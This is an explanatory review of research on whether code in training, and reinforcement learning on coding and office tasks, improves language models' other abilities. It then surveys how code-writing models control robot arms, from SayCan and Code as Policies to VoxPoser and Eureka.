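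The researchers call code "a critical building block for generalization far beyond coding tasks". Their results support a benefit, but "critical" is too strong for an improvement of a few percent in reasoning. They also trained models with 2.8 billion parameters and found the same pattern among training recipes. But the differences they describe at that size are between models that had all trained on code, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen without any.

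### Adding code without removing text

When a fixed amount of training data contains more code, it contains less text, so if the model gets worse at something, either change could be responsible. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, by Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, addresses this with two sets of mixtures of code and text.

In the "competitive" set, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, with code replacing up to 90% of the text. In the "additive" set, every model trained on the full 132 billion tokens of text plus some code, so a mixture with 25% code has 176 billion tokens in total and one with 50% has 264 billion. Because the additive models trained for longer, the researchers also trained text-only models on the same totals. All the models had 374 million parameters, and the researchers trained five for each mixture to allow for chance differences.

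Two of their tests show why the design is useful. In the first, models had to convert an English sentence into a formal description of who did what to whom. The hard examples put familiar phrases in unfamiliar places. For instance, a model that had seen phrases like "on the mat" describe only the object of a sentence might have to interpret one that described the subject. In the second, models had to turn active sentences into passive ones, so both the question and the answer were in ordinary English. The researchers gave the models practice on each task before testing them.

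The table compares four ways to train a model, using the straight lines that Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen fitted to their results. The first row gives ranges because they fitted a separate line to each set of mixtures.

| Training data | Formal descriptions, hard examples | Active to passive |
|---|---|---|
| 132 billion tokens of text | 16–19% | 78–91% |
| 66 billion of text, 66 billion of code | 26% | 69% |
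| 132 billion of text, 132 billion of code | 24% | 64% |
| 264 billion tokens of text | 15% | 82% |

On the first test, doubling the text had no effect on accuracy, while adding the same amount of code raised it by about eight points. Code helped even when it replaced half the text. This is the cleanest evidence in these experiments that code can improve performance on a task that isn't programming, because it rules out extra data and missing text as explanations. However, the answers resemble code, with brackets and named slots to fill.

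In the second test, by contrast, models trained on code were worse at producing passive sentences, even when they had been trained on just as much English as the model in the first row. Losing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the fitted line, longer training on text also seems to have done some harm, but code did more.

The wider tests showed the same division. Code improved multiple-choice arithmetic, and the effect grew with the number of digits. For five-digit numbers, the fitted accuracy in the additive set rose from 19% with no code to 39% when half the data was code. The researchers report no fitted line for text-only models trained for the same length on this test, so longer training may account for some of the gain. When code replaced text, arithmetic accuracy rose until code made up 40% to 50% of the data, then tended to fall.

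Performance on other tasks fell in both sets of mixtures. These tasks included answering general knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has, and identifying the shared root of several words. They also included puzzles that require reasoning but no formal notation, about imaginary situations such as the postal service losing a soul that the devil has bought. The researchers suggest that a higher proportion of code weakens the tendencies a model needs for ordinary language. Another possible explanation is that code takes up some of the limited capacity of such small networks.

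The researchers measured code's effect on every non-programming task in BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests, to see whether it helped overall. They then shuffled the code percentages among the results to see how large an effect chance alone would produce. In the multiple-choice tests with a fixed amount of data, code significantly increased the differences between tasks and improved the most favourable quarter of results, but it did not significantly change the average. On this evidence, code made a small model better at some things and worse at others, rather than improving its reasoning in general.

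### Which features of code help

In tests by Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, models trained on code seem to have become better at working out which noun filled which role. Programs may provide practice at this because they reuse the same variables and functions in new combinations. The researchers also checked whether the gains came from practice at producing tidy output, since code requires brackets to close, quotation marks to pair up and names to come before values. They counted the formal descriptions with balanced brackets and found that code made little difference to that count in most cases, even where it improved accuracy.

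Tidy output may still matter for tool use. A coding agent requests a tool by writing a short message in a strict format, with braces, colons and quoted names. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), which concerns small language models, argues that a model pretrained on 65% code will produce these sequences readily, while a model trained mostly on prose will have a strong tendency to write something else. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the bracket count. Petty's models were fine-tuned on the required format before the test, so even those pretrained without code had a chance to learn it, whereas an untuned model has only what it learned in pretraining.

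Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, investigated the question by training models on code altered in different ways. They collected 120,000 programming requests and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answer them in ten programming languages. In some copies of the answers, they removed spaces and line breaks, made variable names meaningless, or replaced commands such as "if" with nonsense words. In others, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the programs as flowcharts, numbered steps in plain English, or pseudocode, an informal outline that no computer can run. They trained existing models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters separately on each version, running 3,331 experiments in total.

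Almost every alteration to the programs reduced performance somewhat. Changing a program's layout or form generally did more harm than changing its names and comments, particularly for mathematics and programming. Yet on tasks other than writing programs, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, and sometimes better. Even programs with misleading comments or invented syntax remained competitive. Plain English descriptions of the same procedures generally did worst.

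Models seem to benefit from a compact, regular layout that makes conditions, loops and the order of operations easy to see. The results count against the idea that the benefit comes from code being correct or executable. The plain English version failed, which suggests that listing the steps is not enough. The choice of programming language also made a small difference. Python often worked best for language tasks, while Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics.

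However, these models had already been pretrained, normally on data that includes code. Training on damaged programs might work because they resemble code the model has already seen, and it might be useless for a model that had never seen an undamaged program. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which data can bring out an existing ability than of how the ability first develops.

Its evidence that code helps at all is also modest outside programming and mathematics. Waheed and colleagues compared four versions of each model: one with no extra training, one trained on code, one on natural language and one on an equal mixture of the two. One of the two versions with code came first on 64% of the natural-language tasks, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The natural-language examples also covered different questions from the programming examples, so the training data differed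 in subject matter as well as format.

The quality of the code may also matter. Aryabumi and colleagues trained models entirely on code. Replacing 10% of the code with Python problems whose solutions had been formally verified improved reasoning in ordinary language by 9%. In another model, replacing 15% with notebooks, discussions of software problems and Stack Exchange threads improved it by 6.3%. But these models were trained on no ordinary text, so almost any well-written English might have helped them. When training also included plenty of text, the gain from the verified problems fell to about 2%.

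The explanations around code could therefore account for some of the benefit. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen also suspect this, because they left programmers' comments in their data, and comments pair a piece of code with a description of its purpose. In a much larger experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model did better at difficult mathematics when trained without standalone programs. That result is consistent with explained code supplying most of the benefit, since both of their models had explained code in their training data.

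That result appears to conflict with the arithmetic improvement in Petty's experiment, but the tests are very different. Choosing the product of two large numbers from a list is much easier than solving a difficult problem. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the code with more of everything else in their corpus, while Petty's models had only general web text as the alternative. Code may be better for learning mathematics than average web pages but worse than carefully selected text.

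### Small models and written tests

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those in commercial use. VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs' performance at non-coding tasks* reports that cost prevented Aryabumi and colleagues from testing very large models. They expect their findings to hold because the pattern was the same at 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only two sizes. Their longest comparison with a text-only model used 400 billion tokens, less than a tenth of Olmo 3's total. A larger model might benefit more from code, because it can learn abstract patterns that a small one misses, or less, because it sees enough good text to learn the same patterns without code. Zhao's result makes a smaller benefit hard to dismiss.

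Another limitation is that the tests consist of written questions, many of them multiple-choice, and none requires a model to see a room or control a machine. The task closest to household robotics, about serving pot pies, tests whether a model can put steps in order. Evidence that code improves written planning would be encouraging for that part of a robot's job, but it has little bearing on whether the robot can find a plate and pick it up without dropping it.

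These experiments varied the code in pretraining or in the examples a model learned to imitate. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen did not study how code in pretraining interacts with later stages of training. None of the experiments tested reinforcement learning on programming problems, which now contributes much of a coding agent's skill. Reinforcement learning may teach a model something it doesn't learn from predicting the text of finished programs.

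## Do gains in coding reach other kinds of computer work?

If reinforcement learning on programming problems teaches a model to plan or to check its work, the model's scores should also rise on tests unlike its training problems. Researchers have tested this with several models since 2025.

### Fixing bugs and answering other questions

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model that already followed instructions well. They gave it bug reports from public software projects, along with the relevant files, and had it write a fix. The reward, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the text of the fix matched the one the project had accepted. An answer in the wrong format earned −1. They did not run the programs, so a correct fix could earn a low reward if its text differed from the accepted one.

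For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate worked solutions, mixed with examples of general coding and conversation. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Completing programs that use software libraries | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
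| Predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Mathematics appears to have improved by 10.5 points, but the gain shrinks to 2.8 when the grader also accepts another common way of marking the final answer. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from marking the final answer in the way the stricter grader required. The general knowledge score rose by a third of a point. The paper's summary lists library use among five areas that improved, but both library scores are identical to the original model's.

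The largest solid gain was in predicting what a program will do, which is still a coding task. The comparison with imitation is more encouraging, because the copy trained by imitation got worse at tasks involving short functions, libraries and general knowledge, while reinforcement learning on a single narrow task caused no measurable decline on other tasks.

### Why mathematics so often improves

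In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) obtained much larger gains in mathematics with a model that set its own exercises. Each exercise consisted of a short Python program, its input and its output. The model had to work out one of the three from the other two, and a Python interpreter checked the answer. The model also earned a reward for setting useful exercises. This reward was zero if the model always or never solved the exercise, and otherwise one minus its success rate, so an exercise it solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75.

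The researchers used two versions of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each with 7 billion parameters. The general version gained 10.9 points on average across mathematics tests. The version specialised for code gained 15.2, starting 3.6 points behind the general one and finishing 0.7 ahead. Larger coding models also improved more, with overall gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

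But other coding models trained with reinforcement learning gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The type of exercise may explain the difference. A model predicting a program's output has to do the calculation itself, step by step, much as it would in a mathematics problem, while a model writing a program can leave the calculation to the computer.

Neither experiment shows whether code is better practice than other subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time, then tested them on all six. The subjects were mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables of data, and "simulation", which means predicting a program's input or output without running it.

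The model readily improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects, but it barely improved at logic, tables and simulation unless trained on them directly. The simulation result is surprising because simulation is so close to programming, and Wei and colleagues saw a large gain on a similar test. The difficulty of the tests may explain the conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that training on other subjects helped with easier mathematics and programming tests, did much less for competition problems, and did almost nothing for the hardest tests, one of which was a simulation test.

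They suspect the pattern reflects pretraining. Qwen's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on almost any subject could help the model use what it had already learned. They cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. This is a reason for caution about gains like those in *Absolute Zero*, which also came from Qwen models.

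Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six subjects and tested it on a mathematics competition. It did better than the original model with one attempt per problem, but the original caught up when each had 64 attempts. The original could already find the solutions, only less reliably. The 32-billion-parameter model, however, kept its advantage in mathematics, and both sizes learned to solve logic puzzles that the original models could not solve.

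Training on code can bring out much less on factual questions. Practice at debugging may help a model reason carefully, but it can't supply the date of a treaty that the model never learned. The flat general-knowledge score in *SWE-RL* fits this explanation. The science questions on which Cheng and colleagues found gains usually require reasoning as well as facts. Nearly all the tests in these experiments have answers that a program can mark, so they provide little evidence about whether training on code makes a model better at open-ended work, such as writing a report or advising a client.

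Transfer can also be negative. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a broad set of mathematics problems with a harder selection, the model's score on a difficult competition rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score for writing short Python programs fell from 82.3 to 73.1. Training on a mixture of all six subjects generally matched or beat training on the tested subject alone, but the mixture was six times as large because it included as many problems from each subject as the single-subject sets did. To improve a model's work with tables, a developer may do better to add problems about tables than to rely on code.

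### Learning to finish a job

Reflection AI's prediction was about computer work, and mathematics tests don't measure that. Two experiments in 2026 came closer to testing the prediction by training agents on long tasks. Both are from Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that a small set of expert-written tasks is valuable.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them the model changed an existing software project, and in the other 700 it did a job by typing commands into a computer. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the work passed, so passing 3 of 12 gave a reward of 0.25. If the model broke anything that had previously worked in a project, the reward was zero,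 even if the work passed every check.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to coding, in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, with no software engineering among them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in each experiment.

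| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | SWE-Bench Pro: resolving issues in software projects | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| Coding | DeepSWE: adding features to software projects | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4: varied command-line jobs | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Coding | SWE-Marathon: building complete systems | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Office work | Office tasks held back from training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
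| Office work | Toolathlon: long jobs using several tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| Office work | SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 |

All the tests that Mehta and colleagues used involve coding or command-line work, but some went well beyond the training tasks. Terminal-Bench 4 includes jobs in science, hardware and media, and SWE-Marathon includes builds that can take an agent up to ten hours. However, the largest gains are based on small numbers of tasks, with five of 66 on Terminal-Bench 4 and a rise from one to five out of 20 on SWE-Marathon.

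The researchers argue that the model could already do most of the work and that it learned to finish through training. When the original model failed a DeepSWE task, it typically still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one case it met almost all of 20 requirements but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where it was instructed to.

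The trained model had also become better at checking its own work. One task required a program to solve a two-dimensional physics equation, with no correct answers to compare against. The original model treated the problem as one-dimensional, then tested its program on data that relied on the same assumption. The trained model chose a solution, worked backwards to the problem that would produce it, and used the pair as a test. The training tasks had included nothing like this. Mehta and colleagues chose their examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they show how it succeeded but not how common each habit was.

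*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) breaks coding agents' tasks into components such as reasoning, exploring a project and running existing code. Different tasks use much the same commands for finding and listing files. This overlap helps explain transfer between coding tasks, but an agent clicking through a web form has little use for those commands.

Office training changed how the Qwen model programmed, even though the training included no programming problems. The share of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. It also reread less material. These changes suggest that the model worked more carefully.

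If office tasks can improve coding, the benefit may come from practising long jobs with many requirements and an exact check at the end. Coding provides a lot of that practice. Ritchie and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but call it a hypothesis, because they did not vary the demands of the tasks one at a time. They also did not test an equal amount of software training, which might have improved coding more. And they first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another company's model, so some of the improvement may come from copying Kimi.

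Neither team trained a model only on coding tasks and then measured its performance on office work, which would be the most direct test of Reflection AI's prediction.

### How far other work lagged behind software

The alternative is to check whether released models' other abilities have kept pace with their coding. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of the tasks the model completes 50% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this measure to nine existing benchmarks. METR estimated each time horizon by fitting a curve on which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises.

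Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes in early 2025 and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind, which is consistent with the size of the gap, since a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years.

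A constant gap is hard to interpret because progress in coding might have driven progress in computer use, or developers might have improved both at the same pace. The failures in computer use give a better clue. An analysis of 550 failures on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The models often planned the right steps but clicked in the wrong place, which more programming skill would not fix. Clicking can't be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on a web benchmark that supplied each page as text.

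Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. This is little evidence about whether coding ability transfers, because Tesla built the software as a separate system for driving, not by improving a coding model. METR also used 18 tasks from RLBench, a benchmark for a simulated robot arm, but had limited data. It used the length of the supplied demonstrations as the human completion time, and said it still needed task-by-task results.

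Even the estimate for computer use is rough. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that longer tasks become harder at the same rate as in its software tests. It also warns that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes it easier to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning than on real work. In a later page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

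### Computer use in 2026

On the original OSWorld, people succeeded about 73% of the time and typically took just under two minutes per task. When Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* compared them with AI systems, the best systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Newer models have since been tested on a harder version, OSWorld 2.0. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on it, compared with 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

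The new score is almost the same as the earlier human score, but the two aren't comparable because OSWorld 2.0 has different tasks, and OpenAI used only its offline tasks and gave credit for partly completed ones. Speed improved along with accuracy. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models can now largely find the right place to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate the right item on a crowded screen, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. This is an improvement in vision, and the result gives no evidence that it came from gains in coding.

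OpenAI's announcement also allows a rough check on whether scores in coding and office work rise together. The table compares two successive models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. AutomationBench is one of the tests OpenAI lists under professional work.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 72.7% | 74.1% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 44.5% | 55.8% |
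| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 17.4% | 31.4% |

AutomationBench scores rose steeply at both companies, while DeepSWE scores hardly changed or fell. So models can get much better at office work without getting much better at adding features to software. Scores on Terminal-Bench 4, which consists of long and varied jobs, rose along with AutomationBench scores. This pattern and Surge AI's experiments both suggest that the ability to complete complicated jobs overlaps with programming ability but is distinct from it.

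This is weak evidence about causes, since each pair of models differs in many ways. The leading models' DeepSWE scores are also within about seven points of one another, so the test may no longer measure real progress in coding. But OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's improvement in professional work to advances in computer use combined with "targeted training for professional environments", so the company did not rely on coding practice to produce those skills.

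Computer use was still improving in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced better coding, computer use and professional output together, at lower cost. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff, even though two of them ranked highest on its index of general capability.

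### What a common factor can explain

Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to the scores behind that index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation.

The calculation gives coding no special weight. A benchmark of graduate-level science questions has a weight of 0.30, a programming benchmark 0.29 and a mathematics contest 0.28. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software issues, has a lower weight of 0.23. Even a much higher weight for coding would not show that coding was the cause, because the calculation uses only the scores, not what produced them.

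The common factor does help predict scores. A new model that scores well at programming will probably score well on science questions too. But this doesn't imply that training a model only on more programming would improve its science scores as much, because companies combine many kinds of training and didn't make that change separately.

The smaller second dimension is more informative about computer work. Epoch AI nicknamed it "Claudiness", and Claude models rank highest on it. Its largest positive weights are on a simulated office, two benchmarks of computer use and a factory-building game, while its weights on vision and advanced mathematics are negative. One would expect this pattern if skill with coding agents carried over to operating a computer but not to vision or advanced mathematics.

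One would also expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained for computer use directly, and the company did launch a computer-use feature with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model at the top of the list. The dimension is only slightly larger than random data would produce. Many models also lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which could make the scores look more orderly than they are.

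A later analysis, *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, uses Epoch AI's data on 577 models and 50 benchmarks to group the benchmarks without looking at their content. It assumes that two benchmarks probably measure similar things if the same models do well on both. That assumption is reasonable for sorting benchmarks, but it would mislead anyone looking for causes if the same models do well on both only because developers train for both.

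Epoch AI thinks developers' spending is better evidence than its own statistics. Developers are investing heavily in training tasks for particular industries, which would make little sense if training on coding were enough. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company might pay for specialised training to gain a few extra points even when transfer is strong. Even if transfer is weak, progress can still be broad as long as developers can afford to train for each skill separately.

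Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, to see whether scores still follow general ability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Office work is a poor candidate because companies sell models for it and train them accordingly. Controlling a robot is a better candidate, at least for models with no publicly known robot training.

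## How can a model that writes code control a robot?

A language model's text output has to be turned into numbers for a robot's motors. In the code-as-policy method, the model writes a program whose function calls move the robot. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google, named the method and set out most of the steps that later systems follow.

### From an instruction to a movement

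Suppose a user tells a robot arm to put a red block in a blue bowl. The model can't know which commands this arm accepts, so an engineer writes a prompt that lists the available primitives. The prompts that Liang and colleagues used look like the top of a Python file. Import statements name the primitives, and a few example instructions follow, each written as a comment with the matching code below it. The user's instruction goes at the end as another comment, and the model continues the file.

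The harness checks the new code for risky commands, such as further imports, and then runs it. For perception, some function calls pass a name such as "red block" to a vision model, which finds the object in the camera image. Other software then uses a depth camera to convert that place in the image into a position in the room. For movement, other calls give a target position to a motion planner, which works out a path for the arm, and a controller turns the path into motor commands.

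If the program crashes, the model can read the error message and revise the code, like any coding agent. Liang and colleagues left this step out because the models of 2022 didn't always fix the mistake and sometimes changed what the function did. Newer systems do revise their programs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes two, ALRM and RACAS, which write, run and monitor code in one continuing loop.

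Physical failures are harder to catch. A gripper that closes on empty air may not produce an error message, so the program has to measure the result itself. In a simulated trial by Fu and colleagues, one program checked the height of a cube after trying to lift it. If the cube was still on the table, the program opened the gripper, moved the arm out of the camera's view, took a new image and tried again.

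### The same task with high-level and low-level primitives

With a high-level primitive from Liang and colleagues' system, the whole program for the red block is one line:

```python
# put the red block in the blue bowl
put_first_on_second("red block", "blue bowl")
```

The model has named two objects in the right order, and the primitive does everything else. In Liang and colleagues' real-world tabletop setup, it moved a suction gripper directly above the block, lowered it until it touched something and switched on the suction. It then did the same above the bowl and switched the suction off. The hardware also made the task easier, because the suction cup came straight down and nobody had to decide where to place fingers. The researchers had also given the system a list of the objects on the table.

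The next program does the same job using the low-level primitives that Fu and colleagues provided for a two-fingered gripper. It is simplified, and distances are in metres.

```python
camera = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
rgb = camera["images"]["rgb"]
depth = camera["images"]["depth"][:, :, 0]

# Find the pixels that belong to each object.
block = segment_sam3_text_prompt(rgb, "red block")[0]["mask"]
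bowl = segment_sam3_text_prompt(rgb, "blue bowl")[0]["mask"]

# Choose a grip and convert it from camera to room coordinates.
grips, scores = plan_grasp(depth, camera["intrinsics"], block.astype(int))
grip = camera["pose_mat"] @ grips[scores.argmax()]
position, rotation = grip[:3, 3], to_quaternion(grip[:3, :3])
above_bowl = centre(bowl, depth, camera) + [0, 0, 0.15]

# Pick up the block, carry it over the bowl and let go.
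open_gripper()
move_to_joints(solve_ik(position + [0, 0, 0.10], rotation))
move_to_joints(solve_ik(position, rotation))
close_gripper()
move_to_joints(solve_ik(position + [0, 0, 0.20], rotation))
move_to_joints(solve_ik(above_bowl, rotation))
open_gripper()
```

Now the model has to decide how high to approach, when to close the gripper and how far to lift the block before moving sideways. It also has to write `to_quaternion` and `centre`, because nobody has supplied them. The `centre` function needs some geometry. If a pixel is in column *u* and row *v* of the image and the depth there is *z*, its position relative to the camera is

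x = (u − cₓ) · z / fₓ  and  y = (v − c_y) · z / f_y,

where *c* marks the centre of the image and *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. The function must then convert this position to room coordinates. A program that skips the conversion may run without an error and send the gripper to the wrong place.

Even this version leaves three difficult problems to other software. One neural network finds the objects in the image, another proposes ways to grip the block, and `solve_ik` calculates the angles of the arm's seven joints. Any of them can return a bad result. In one trial, Fu and colleagues' grip function returned a point about 10 centimetres from the robot's base, although the cube was about 70 centimetres away. The model detected the mismatch in the program's printed output and wrote a new version that rejected any grip within 20 centimetres of the base and aimed for the middle of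 the cube instead.

### History: four ways to divide the work, 2022–2023

Before language models wrote robot programs, they chose from fixed lists of skills. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presents Google's SayCan, which restricted the language model PaLM to skills that a kitchen robot already had. PaLM estimated how likely each skill, such as "pick up the sponge", was to be the right next step. A separate network used the camera image to estimate the chance that the robot would complete the skill. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, ran the skill with the highest product and repeated the process until the best choice was "done".

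Multiplying the two numbers kept SayCan from choosing sensible steps at the wrong time. Suppose PaLM rates "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3, but no sponge is in view. If the chances of completing them are 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan's plans were correct for 84% of instructions, compared with 67% when it used only PaLM's ratings.

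The skills took far more work than the planning. Over 11 months, people steered ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations, and the researchers also trained the network that estimated success. They then tested SayCan on 101 instructions, and the robot completed 74% in a mock kitchen. In a real kitchen, 81% of the plans were correct, only slightly fewer than in the mock one, but the robot completed only 60% of the instructions. When the researchers added drawers, all the plans for 21 requests were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls this difficulty in carrying out plans the dexterity problem and says it turned out to be the bigger obstacle for many real tasks.

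Writing programs gave a model more freedom than choosing from a menu of prepared skills. A program can move a robot sideways until its camera detects an apple, or calculate three evenly spaced points between two bowls, even if nobody has prepared a skill for either. Liang and colleagues had Codex write such programs and compared them in simulation with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On familiar tasks that required precise arrangement, CLIPort succeeded 97% of the time and Codex's programs 89%. When the instructions, objects and locations were new, CLIPort almost always failed, while Codex's programs succeeded 62% of the time. The researchers also ran the method on real robots but didn't measure success rates.

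Part of the advantage came from letting the computer do the arithmetic. Liang and colleagues asked 51 questions about positions on a table, such as which block was closest to a bowl. Answers in code were right 98% of the time, compared with 58% for step-by-step reasoning in words and 35% for immediate answers.

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) introduced a similar method at about the same time and added checks to the programs. Before a robot grabs a piece of salmon, for instance, the program checks that the robot is close to it and, if not, sends the robot to find it. The researchers tested the method in a simulated home where people had already defined actions such as "grab", "open" and "switch on". GPT-3 completed 34% of the tasks when the prompts were written as programs and none when they were in plain language, although the plain-language version also depended on a small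 second model to translate its steps into actions.

Codex did slightly better than GPT-3, at 40%, and Singh and colleagues think its training on code was the likely reason. That would support the training claim, but the test had only ten tasks and each model's score varied by about ten points between runs. To test GPT-3 on a real robot arm, they gave it a single primitive that picked up one object and put it in or on another. Seven of nine trials succeeded. The researchers had to drop the checks because their equipment couldn't reliably track what had happened.

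Both methods still needed people to prepare the movements. *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tries to remove this requirement by having GPT-4 write code that marks where the gripper should and shouldn't go. The code divides the space around the robot into a grid of 100 by 100 by 100 cells and gives each cell a value. If the instruction is to open a drawer and watch out for a vase, the cells around the handle get high values and those around the vase get low ones. A motion planner then looks for a path through the high-value cells. It replans five times a second, so the arm can adjust to a moved object without new code from GPT-4.

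On five real tasks, including closing a drawer and sweeping up rubbish, VoxPoser succeeded in 88% of 50 trials. A version of Code as Policies limited to simple primitives, such as moving to a position and opening the gripper, succeeded in 24%. VoxPoser still relied on existing vision models, a planner, a controller and between 5 and 20 worked examples for each part of the program. It was also poor at tasks where the result depends on contact, opening a simulated door in only 7% of attempts. The rate rose to 88% after the system practised for less than three minutes and learned how the door responded.

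Some skills are hard to express as a path at all, such as spinning a pen between five fingers. For these, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write a reward function, the formula that scores a policy's behaviour while it learns by trial and error. One of its formulas, for turning an object in a robot hand, was

reward = 0.5 × orientation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × speed penalty.

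The first term rewards the policy for turning the object towards the target angle, the second rewards it for keeping a fingertip near the object, and the third discourages it from spinning the object too fast.

GPT-4 read the part of the simulator's code that defines what the policy can measure and control, then wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained policies with them and scored those policies on the real goal. GPT-4 then received the best reward function, along with a record of how each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. Each search ran for five rounds, and five separate searches produced 400 reward functions per task.

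In Ma and colleagues' tests on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, GPT-4's reward formulas beat those written by human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The experts' formulas came with the benchmarks, so the comparison was between a large automated search and finished human work. People also supplied the simulator, the measure of success and the learning algorithm. For simulated pen spinning, Ma and colleagues split the training into two stages, in which the policy first learned to turn the pen to random angles and then to spin it repeatedly. A policy trained directly on spinning couldn't complete a single cycle.

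### Six ways to connect a model to a robot

The language models had very different roles in these systems. The table lists the main roles, starting with the one that gives the model the most detailed control.

| Interface | What the language model supplies | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | A force for every joint, many times a second | Passes the commands to the motors |
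| Gripper movements | The gripper's next position, angle and opening | Calculates the joint angles and drives the motors |
| Low-level primitives | A program that locates objects, selects grips and orders the movements | Analyses images, proposes grips and calculates joint angles |
| High-level skills | The choice and order of skills | Carries out each skill from start to finish |
| Supervising a VLA model | Short instructions, such as "pick up the cup" | Turns each instruction and the camera images into movements |
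| Training a new policy | A reward function and sometimes the rest of the training set-up | Learns the movements by trial and error |

VoxPoser falls between gripper movements and low-level primitives, because GPT-4's code describes the space and a planner chooses the movements. The model can be slower in the lower rows, but a less detailed interface doesn't always mean an easier physical task. In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote reward functions and never chose finger movements, yet training with those functions produced some of the most dexterous behaviour of the period.

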